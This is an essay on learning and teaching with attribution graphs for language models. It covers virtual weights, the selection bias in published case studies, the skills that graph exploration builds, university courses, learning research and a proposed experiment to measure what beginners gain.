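An attribution graph describes what a model does on one prompt, whatever type of node it uses. Lindsey and colleagues compare these graphs to execution traces, records of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

To study connections across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues calculated virtual weights, the part of the connection between two features that stays the same on every prompt. For a CLT, they added up the source feature's decoder vectors for the layers before the target feature, then took the dot product of that sum with the target's encoder vector. Many of the largest weights were meaningless because they linked features that are never active together, a problem the researchers call interference.

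To reduce it, they multiplied each virtual weight V by the source's average activation, counting a text more heavily when the target is more active on it:

adjusted weight = V · E[a_target · a_source] / E[a_target]

Here E means the average over many texts. If two features have a virtual weight of 5.0 but are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. If the virtual weight is only 0.1 but the source's average activation is 20, the adjusted weight is 2.0. The adjustment removes interference, but it also makes the ranking depend heavily on which features tend to occur together.

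Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem of inactive features, because it also misses suppression. If a "known person" feature always keeps a "can't answer" feature off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is zero however strong the suppression is.

Most connections made sense once Ameisen and colleagues restricted the analysis to addition, keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums described earlier. Features for a sum ending in 5, for example, received input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. These connections are much better evidence of a general method than the graph for 36 + 59, but few subjects have such a complete list of cases.

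For most questions, the practical alternative is to make graphs for several related prompts and see which steps recur. If a step representing the state appears for Dallas, Oakland and eight other cities, a reader can make a claim about how that model answers that kind of question. The claim wouldn't cover other models, and exceptions would be worth reporting because they may show where the model reaches its answer differently.

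### Why published examples look so clear

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which contains the best-known case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. The published examples come mostly from that quarter.

Ameisen and colleagues say they also selected cases where attention wasn't the most interesting part of the computation. They found many other cases where frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless".

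Suppose researchers try 40 prompts, get a satisfying explanation for 10, and publish those 10. Even if each explanation is correct and experiments support it, a reader who sees only those 10 would think the method works every time, when it worked for one prompt in four. The reader also can't tell which kinds of prompt the method fails on unless the researchers describe some failures, as Ameisen and colleagues did for Aunt Sally, the history question and the scrambled request for passwords.

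The figure of a quarter is a rough guide, because it depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as satisfying and on prompts they chose because they seemed worth studying. The researchers were also experts, using a large CLT on a more capable model than those in the explorer. If a learner had the same success rate and each prompt were independent, the chance of getting no satisfying graph would be about 32% with four prompts (0.75⁴) and 10% with eight.

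Shared graphs on Neuronpedia probably have a similar bias, since people have little reason to annotate and share a graph they couldn't understand. A class could avoid adding to this bias by choosing its prompts before making any graphs, then recording the result for every prompt.

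## Which skills does exploring graphs build, and what is the evidence?

A beginner can have a graph on the screen within minutes, but how much they learn from it probably depends on what they do before they see it and after they think they understand it. The table pairs six skills with a task for each. The tasks are adapted from published exercises unless marked as suggestions, and all the signs of success are suggestions.

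| Skill | Task | Sign of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting intermediate steps | Before generating a graph, write down the expected steps and at least one rival route | The graph supports one route and counts against the other |
| Tracing backwards | Follow the strongest inputs from one output back to the prompt | A second reader, working alone, finds the same main path |
| Naming a feature | Name it from its example texts, then predict where it will be active in new ones | At least nine correct predictions out of ten |
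| Comparing graphs | Suggestion: change one word that should matter, then one that shouldn't | Only the first change alters the proposed circuit |
| Predicting a steering result | Write down the expected answer and its probability, then steer | Predictions made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time |
| Recognising a failure | Suggestion: decide whether each of a dozen graphs answers a given question | The learner rejects the poor graphs and keeps the good ones |

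### Practising the six skills

In an exercise from Northeastern University's *Week 8*, students study how a model processes puns. They spend 15 minutes gathering their findings from earlier weeks and writing a hypothesis about which layers, token positions and attention patterns matter. They then run an automated search for 25 minutes and compare the results with their hypothesis. The search scores attention heads and doesn't use attribution graphs, but the same sequence would work just as well with graphs.

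A good prompt for this has two plausible routes to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues published a Gemma graph for 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', French for 'The opposite of "small" is "'. One learner might expect features for French words all the way through, while another might expect features for smallness and opposites that work in any language, with French appearing only near the output. Each prediction includes features that the other doesn't, so the graph can provide evidence against one of them.

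The Dallas prompt is less useful here because almost anyone would guess the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether a language model could simply guess the outline of a circuit from the task. A class could check this by first asking a chatbot to predict the circuit. A learner could have written any steps it gets right without reading the graph. Addition is a harder test, since few people would predict a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

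It helps to practise tracing backwards on a graph that someone has already explained before trying one of the unanalysed graphs that Anthropic released with the tools. If two readers disagree about the main path, they can compare their lists of nodes to find the step where they first chose different ones.

Learners can borrow a test that Ameisen and colleagues used for feature descriptions. The researchers took two random features, gave a language model the texts that most strongly activate each, and asked it which of the two a new text would activate. A learner who guesses has a 50% chance of being right each time, a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine.

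But two random features are usually easy to tell apart, even for a learner whose name for one of them is too narrow or too broad. Ameisen and colleagues also had a language model guess which of two prompts activated a feature, using pairs that differed in one important way. This tests the name on the kind of distinction a circuit depends on.

Grammatically ambiguous sentences are good material for comparing graphs. In "Because the suspect changed the file", the file is what the suspect changed if the next words are "he was arrested", but it begins a new clause if they are "was discarded". Lindsey and colleagues report that Hanna and Mueller found features in Llama-3.2-1B that track the ends of clauses and the subjects of sentences, and that changing these features changed how the model continued the text.

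A learner could replace "changed" with "coughed". "Coughed" can't take "the file" as its object, so "the file" has to begin a new clause, and features for subjects should be more active on "file". Replacing "suspect" with "lawyer" shouldn't have this effect, but it serves as a control because almost any edit alters some features. For example, if changing the verb replaced 40 of the 100 features in a graph and changing the noun replaced 35, most of the 40 replacements might have nothing to do with grammar.

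Predictions about steering are more informative when learners attach a probability, such as a 60% chance that the model will output "Sacramento". Comparing these probabilities with the results of many trials can show whether a learner is too confident.

Recognising a failed graph is harder to score. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, so a learner who rejects every graph would be right about three times in four. If 3 of 12 graphs answer the question, rejecting all 12 gives 9 correct decisions. Keeping 2 of the 3 good graphs and rejecting 7 of the 9 poor ones also gives 9, but it takes skill. A teacher therefore has to count rejected good graphs separately from accepted poor ones, and ask for the reason behind each rejection: too much error, a step that depends on attention, or a feature that stayed inactive.

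### Skills that need other work

Someone can become good at all six tasks without knowing how to train a transcoder. In a tutorial, the blogger DDigimon describes training a small transformer on about a million examples to find paths through networks of up to ten points, and then training one transcoder per layer. This ran on a single consumer graphics card, but DDigimon still had to choose the number of features, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the point at which an inactive feature counts as dead. DDigimon also tried a cross-layer transcoder but abandoned it because it needed too much compute. A user of the explorer inherits these choices from whoever trained the transcoders.

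Exploring graphs also gives little practice in designing experiments over a dataset. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles capital cities in general has to decide which cities to include, how to vary the wording and what to measure. One of the common pitfalls Northeastern lists is that circuits from one dataset may not generalise to others, and a learner who works on one prompt at a time won't notice this problem.

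Another skill is combining many graphs. DDigimon merged the results for 100 samples and ranked the nodes with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Words such as "the" and "to" ranked as especially influential. The explorer doesn't provide the comparison needed to tell whether this reveals something about the model or only how often those words occur.

Lindsey and colleagues divide the study of a model's internals into methods that generate hypotheses and methods that test a specific one. Attribution graphs generate hypotheses. Steering in the explorer lets a learner do some of the testing, but they also need other methods, such as probes, which are small networks that test whether a model represents a chosen concept. Watching how a model behaves on well-chosen prompts is also a skill, and Lindsey and colleagues write that there is "an art to doing it well".

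### Videos and notebooks

*Attribution Graphs for Dummies* is the main video introduction. According to Lin, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire explain in its two parts what the graphs are and how to generate and analyse them. Lin made a separate video about steering. The video version of Latent Space's podcast interview with Emmanuel Ameisen, *The Utility of Interpretability*, demonstrates the explorer.

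Videos show which nodes an expert opens and which the expert ignores. This is hard to learn from a finished diagram. But a viewer can follow every step and still be unable to choose the next one. One suggestion is for viewers to practice choosing by pausing before each click and writing down which node they would open.

Google PAIR, a Google group that makes interactive explanations of machine learning, embeds a Neuronpedia demo in one of its articles. Readers steer a Gemma model with different features and see how its behaviour changes. The demo uses a sparse autoencoder and has no graph, so readers can practise steering but not tracing circuits.

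The main tutorial notebook from Hanna and colleagues reproduces published findings from start to finish. Other notebooks cover drawing circuits, choosing what a graph should explain, and changing features. One contains Gemma-2-2B graphs that already have annotations and interventions, so a learner can trace a graph first and then check their work against the annotations.

### What courses ask students to do

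The most detailed exercises come from ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety. According to *New ARENA material*, students first build attribution graphs from scratch, without Neuronpedia or circuit-tracer. They write the code that records the model's activations, runs the backward passes, calculates the edges and prunes the graph. They then use circuit-tracer to experiment with features and supernodes. Each set of exercises takes one or two days, and students should already have built a transformer.

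A clear advantage of this order is that someone who has written the pruning code knows that a missing node may simply have fallen below a threshold. However, the order excludes most beginners, since they have to build a transformer first. The announcement recommends using AI assistants to get through the material faster and completing only selected exercises by hand, but a student who lets an assistant write the pruning code may lose some of that advantage.

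ARENA also includes exercises on how interpretability work can fail. In one, students have to explain why a steering experiment didn't work. That exercise belongs to a set about harmful behaviour that spreads after narrow training, not to the set on attribution graphs, but the idea would suit graphs well. Earlier ARENA material, described in *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders*, has students rebuild the displays that researchers use to interpret features, which is good preparation for naming features.

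A Northeastern University course (2026) uses both tools. Its students work in teams to study how language models represent concepts from other academic fields. In the second week, they can explore Neuronpedia or use the logit lens, a simple way to read a model's intermediate predictions. In the eighth week, they get a circuit-tracer notebook. The timed exercise on puns uses other methods, including causal tests on the most important attention heads in the final 20 minutes.

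The word "threshold" can confuse students who move between methods, because raising it can have opposite effects. Northeastern warns that a pruning threshold set too high removes important components. This is true of methods that delete every edge below a minimum effect, but in the explorer, a higher threshold removes less.

A new interpretability course at Stanford received more than 200 applications for spring 2026. Its schedule lists a guest lecture by Jack Lindsey and notebooks on steering, causal methods and designing counterfactuals (changed inputs that test a specific claim), but no exercise with circuit-tracer. For the final project, described in *CS 221M Final Project Description*, students reproduce a key experiment from a recent paper, which could be one about attribution graphs. Staff grade whether students replicated a key figure and whether classmates could follow the explanation.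 These criteria are sensible for a replication, but a student could meet them without judging an unfamiliar graph.

*Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models* (Carcassi, 2025) describes a project course at the University of Amsterdam in which groups apply existing libraries, including ones for transcoders and circuit finding. *Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Geva and Gottesman, 2025), a course at Tel Aviv University, spends one week on describing features and another on circuit discovery. Its scheduled exercises cover only the first five weeks, so none covers circuit discovery, which comes in the ninth.

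Elsewhere, students mainly read about the method. In *Week 6* of a fellowship run by MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, fellows are asked to describe what attribution graphs let researchers discover and to give the best case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deception. Stanford's *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI* lists *Circuit Tracing* and the circuit-tracer release alongside "cautionary tales" about explanations that are fragile, contradictory or merely plausible. A free session in Atlanta in September 2025, listed in Tech Jobs for Good's *Reviewing* (2025), combined a talk on the review by Lindsey and colleagues with a discussion of how to contribute to open-source work.

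### Evidence on learning

None of these courses, videos or notebooks includes data on what people learn from exploring attribution graphs. Northeastern University invited its students to join a study of learning outcomes, but that study covers the whole course. The closest evidence comes from other tools and subjects.

Interactive explainers are the tools most similar to interactive attribution graphs. CNN Explainer shows how a small image classifier turns a picture into a label, and lets users look inside each operation. Wang, Turko, Shaikh and colleagues (2020) watched 16 students use it, then asked for their opinions, and the students generally found it helpful and enjoyable. This suggests that an interactive display can engage beginners, but the study had no comparison group and measured opinions, so it can't show that the students learned more than they would have from a textbook.

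Cho, Kim, Karpekov and colleagues (2024) introduced a similar tool, *Transformer Explainer*, which runs GPT-2 in the browser, but their paper doesn't test what users learn. Both tools display the network's actual calculations, whereas an attribution graph shows a reconstruction with learned features. Its users therefore have to learn both how to read the graph and when to distrust it.

The evidence for making predictions first is better, though it comes from live physics demonstrations. In *Classroom Demonstrations*, Crouch, Fagen, Callan and colleagues (2004) compared four ways of presenting demonstrations in an introductory university course and tested students at the end of the semester.

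| What students did | Correct outcome | Correct explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw no demonstration | 61% | 22% |
| Watched | 70% | 24% |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% |

Watching without predicting hardly improved the students' explanations. Predicting first helped more, although most students still couldn't explain what had happened. This supports writing down a prediction before opening a graph, which takes almost no effort.

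A physics demonstration shows what really happens, though, whereas an attribution graph may be incomplete or misleading. A learner who predicts a "Texas" node and then sees one may become more confident in a circuit that nobody has tested. The most useful predictions are about how the original model will respond to steering or changed prompts, because the model's behaviour is what corresponds to the result of a physics demonstration.

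Research on interpretability tools gives reasons for caution. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about their use of two tools that show how each input affects a model's predictions. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

These participants had trouble even though they already worked with data. Their tools were much simpler than an attribution graph, which suggests that graph readers could have at least as much trouble. But the models were also different, and the participants were trying to do a job rather than learn. People might do better in a course that teaches them to look for errors.

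People's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work may explain part of the problem. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, then to write a detailed explanation of how each one works. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Across 12 studies, it was stronger for explanations than for facts or procedures, and it was most robust for devices with visible parts.

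An attribution graph makes many parts visible, so it could well produce the same illusion. This is an inference, since none of the 12 studies involved a language model. An easy way to try the remedy would be for learners to rate their understanding of a circuit, close the graph, write down what causes each step and how they know, and then rate themselves again.

### Should beginners start with graphs?

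One argument for exploring graphs early is that it motivates learners. DDigimon took up the subject after being "genuinely stunned" by Anthropic's case studies. A reader who had taken a long break from the ARENA course wrote under the announcement of its new exercises that the material made them want to return. These are only two people, both already interested, but exploring a first graph takes much less effort than a course that begins with matrix multiplication.

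Exploration may also build intuition that is hard to get from reading. Someone who has followed twenty graphs will have seen vague features, duplicated concepts and paths that end in error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues argue that existing tools, though imperfect, are good enough to answer many important research questions, and that using them will show which improvements matter. A beginner could also learn the tools' limits by using them.

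The opposing concern is that a polished graph makes it too easy to tell a plausible story. The reader picks, groups and names the nodes, then sees a tidy diagram that seems to confirm those choices. Beginners also have little basis for doubting the diagram. If nine of their first ten examples come from published case studies and the tenth graph is confusing, the confusion looks like their own mistake.

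A student presentation at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, on the paper by Ameisen and colleagues, shows how caution and overconfidence can coexist. Conor Miller-Lynch correctly lists several limitations, including that the method explains only the OV part of attention and that parts of it are highly qualitative. But on the slide about suppressing features in the basketball example, he writes that the result "validates the features". Suppression shows that the features affect the answer, but not that their names are right. The slide may just be shorthand, and one presentation can't show how common the mistake is.

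Both sides could be right, because a learner can become both more interested and more overconfident. The evidence favours exploration that starts with a prediction and ends with a test on the original model. It doesn't settle whether beginners should use graphs before learning the underlying mathematics, or whether the graphs help them understand models at all.

### A study that could decide

One possible study would recruit people who know roughly how a transformer works but have never used an attribution graph, and randomly assign them to three groups. Each group would get the same short lecture and three hours of practice with Gemma-2-2B.

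- The free exploration group uses the explorer with well-known examples and no fixed procedure.
- The structured group uses the explorer on a mixture of clear and confusing prompts, writes predictions first and tests them by steering.
- The comparison group never sees a graph. It studies the same model by changing prompts and observing the answers.

The comparison group needs a real activity, because otherwise the study might only show that three hours of practice is better than none. Changing prompts is a serious alternative to exploring graphs, since researchers have learned a great deal about language models from behaviour alone.

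Afterwards, everyone would answer questions about 20 unseen prompts. The researchers would choose these by a fixed rule before generating any graphs, so that the set includes prompts on which the method fails. Each question would describe a change to the prompt, and participants would choose one of four answers and state how confident they are. Running the original model would determine the correct answer. Participants would have no graphs for this part, because it tests whether they understand the model better, not whether they can operate the tool.

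A second part would test whether they can judge evidence. Participants would see finished graphs with proposed explanations and rate how likely each explanation is to pass a steering test. In a few of the graphs, the researchers would have swapped the labels of two groups of features. The comparison group would first need a brief guide to reading graphs, and the researchers would have to report that group's results separately because it would have had less practice with the display. A learner who relies on how convincing a graph looks would be about as confident in the altered graphs as in the rest.

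Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches their success. A simple measure is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability of being right, and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose two learners each get 60% of the questions right, but one is always 90% confident and the other is always 60% confident.

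| Learner | Correct | Confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 0.33 |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.24 |

An ordinary test would give both learners the same mark, but the second has a better Brier score. The first learner's score is worse than the 0.25 a person would get by saying 50% every time.

If both explorer groups predict the model's behaviour better than the comparison group and are no more overconfident, that would support early exploration. If their confidence rises but their accuracy doesn't, the critics are right. If only the structured group improves, the procedure matters more than access to the tool. Because the two explorer groups would also see different prompts, a follow-up study would have to separate the effect of predicting from the effect of seeing confusing graphs.

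The study would need more people than one small class can provide, so several universities would probably have to take part. Suppose overconfidence has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across participants. Each group would then need about 63 people, or 189 across three groups, to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level.

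Lindsey and colleagues propose another useful measure, the time it takes to get from a new behaviour to a correct hypothesis that has passed a test. They also suggest teaching models false facts and seeing how well different tools reveal them. The researchers could add such a fact to Gemma-2-2B and time how long each group takes to find it. They might not have to train new transcoders, since a notebook from Hanna and colleagues already applies the base Gemma model's transcoders to its instruction-tuned version. They would still have to check that the extra training hadn't made the error nodes much larger.

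The researchers would need to measure interest separately, because ratings given right after a session may only reflect novelty. They could give all three groups access to the explorer for a month and count how many people investigate a prompt of their own. A second test with new prompts at the end of the month would show whether any gain in understanding had lasted.
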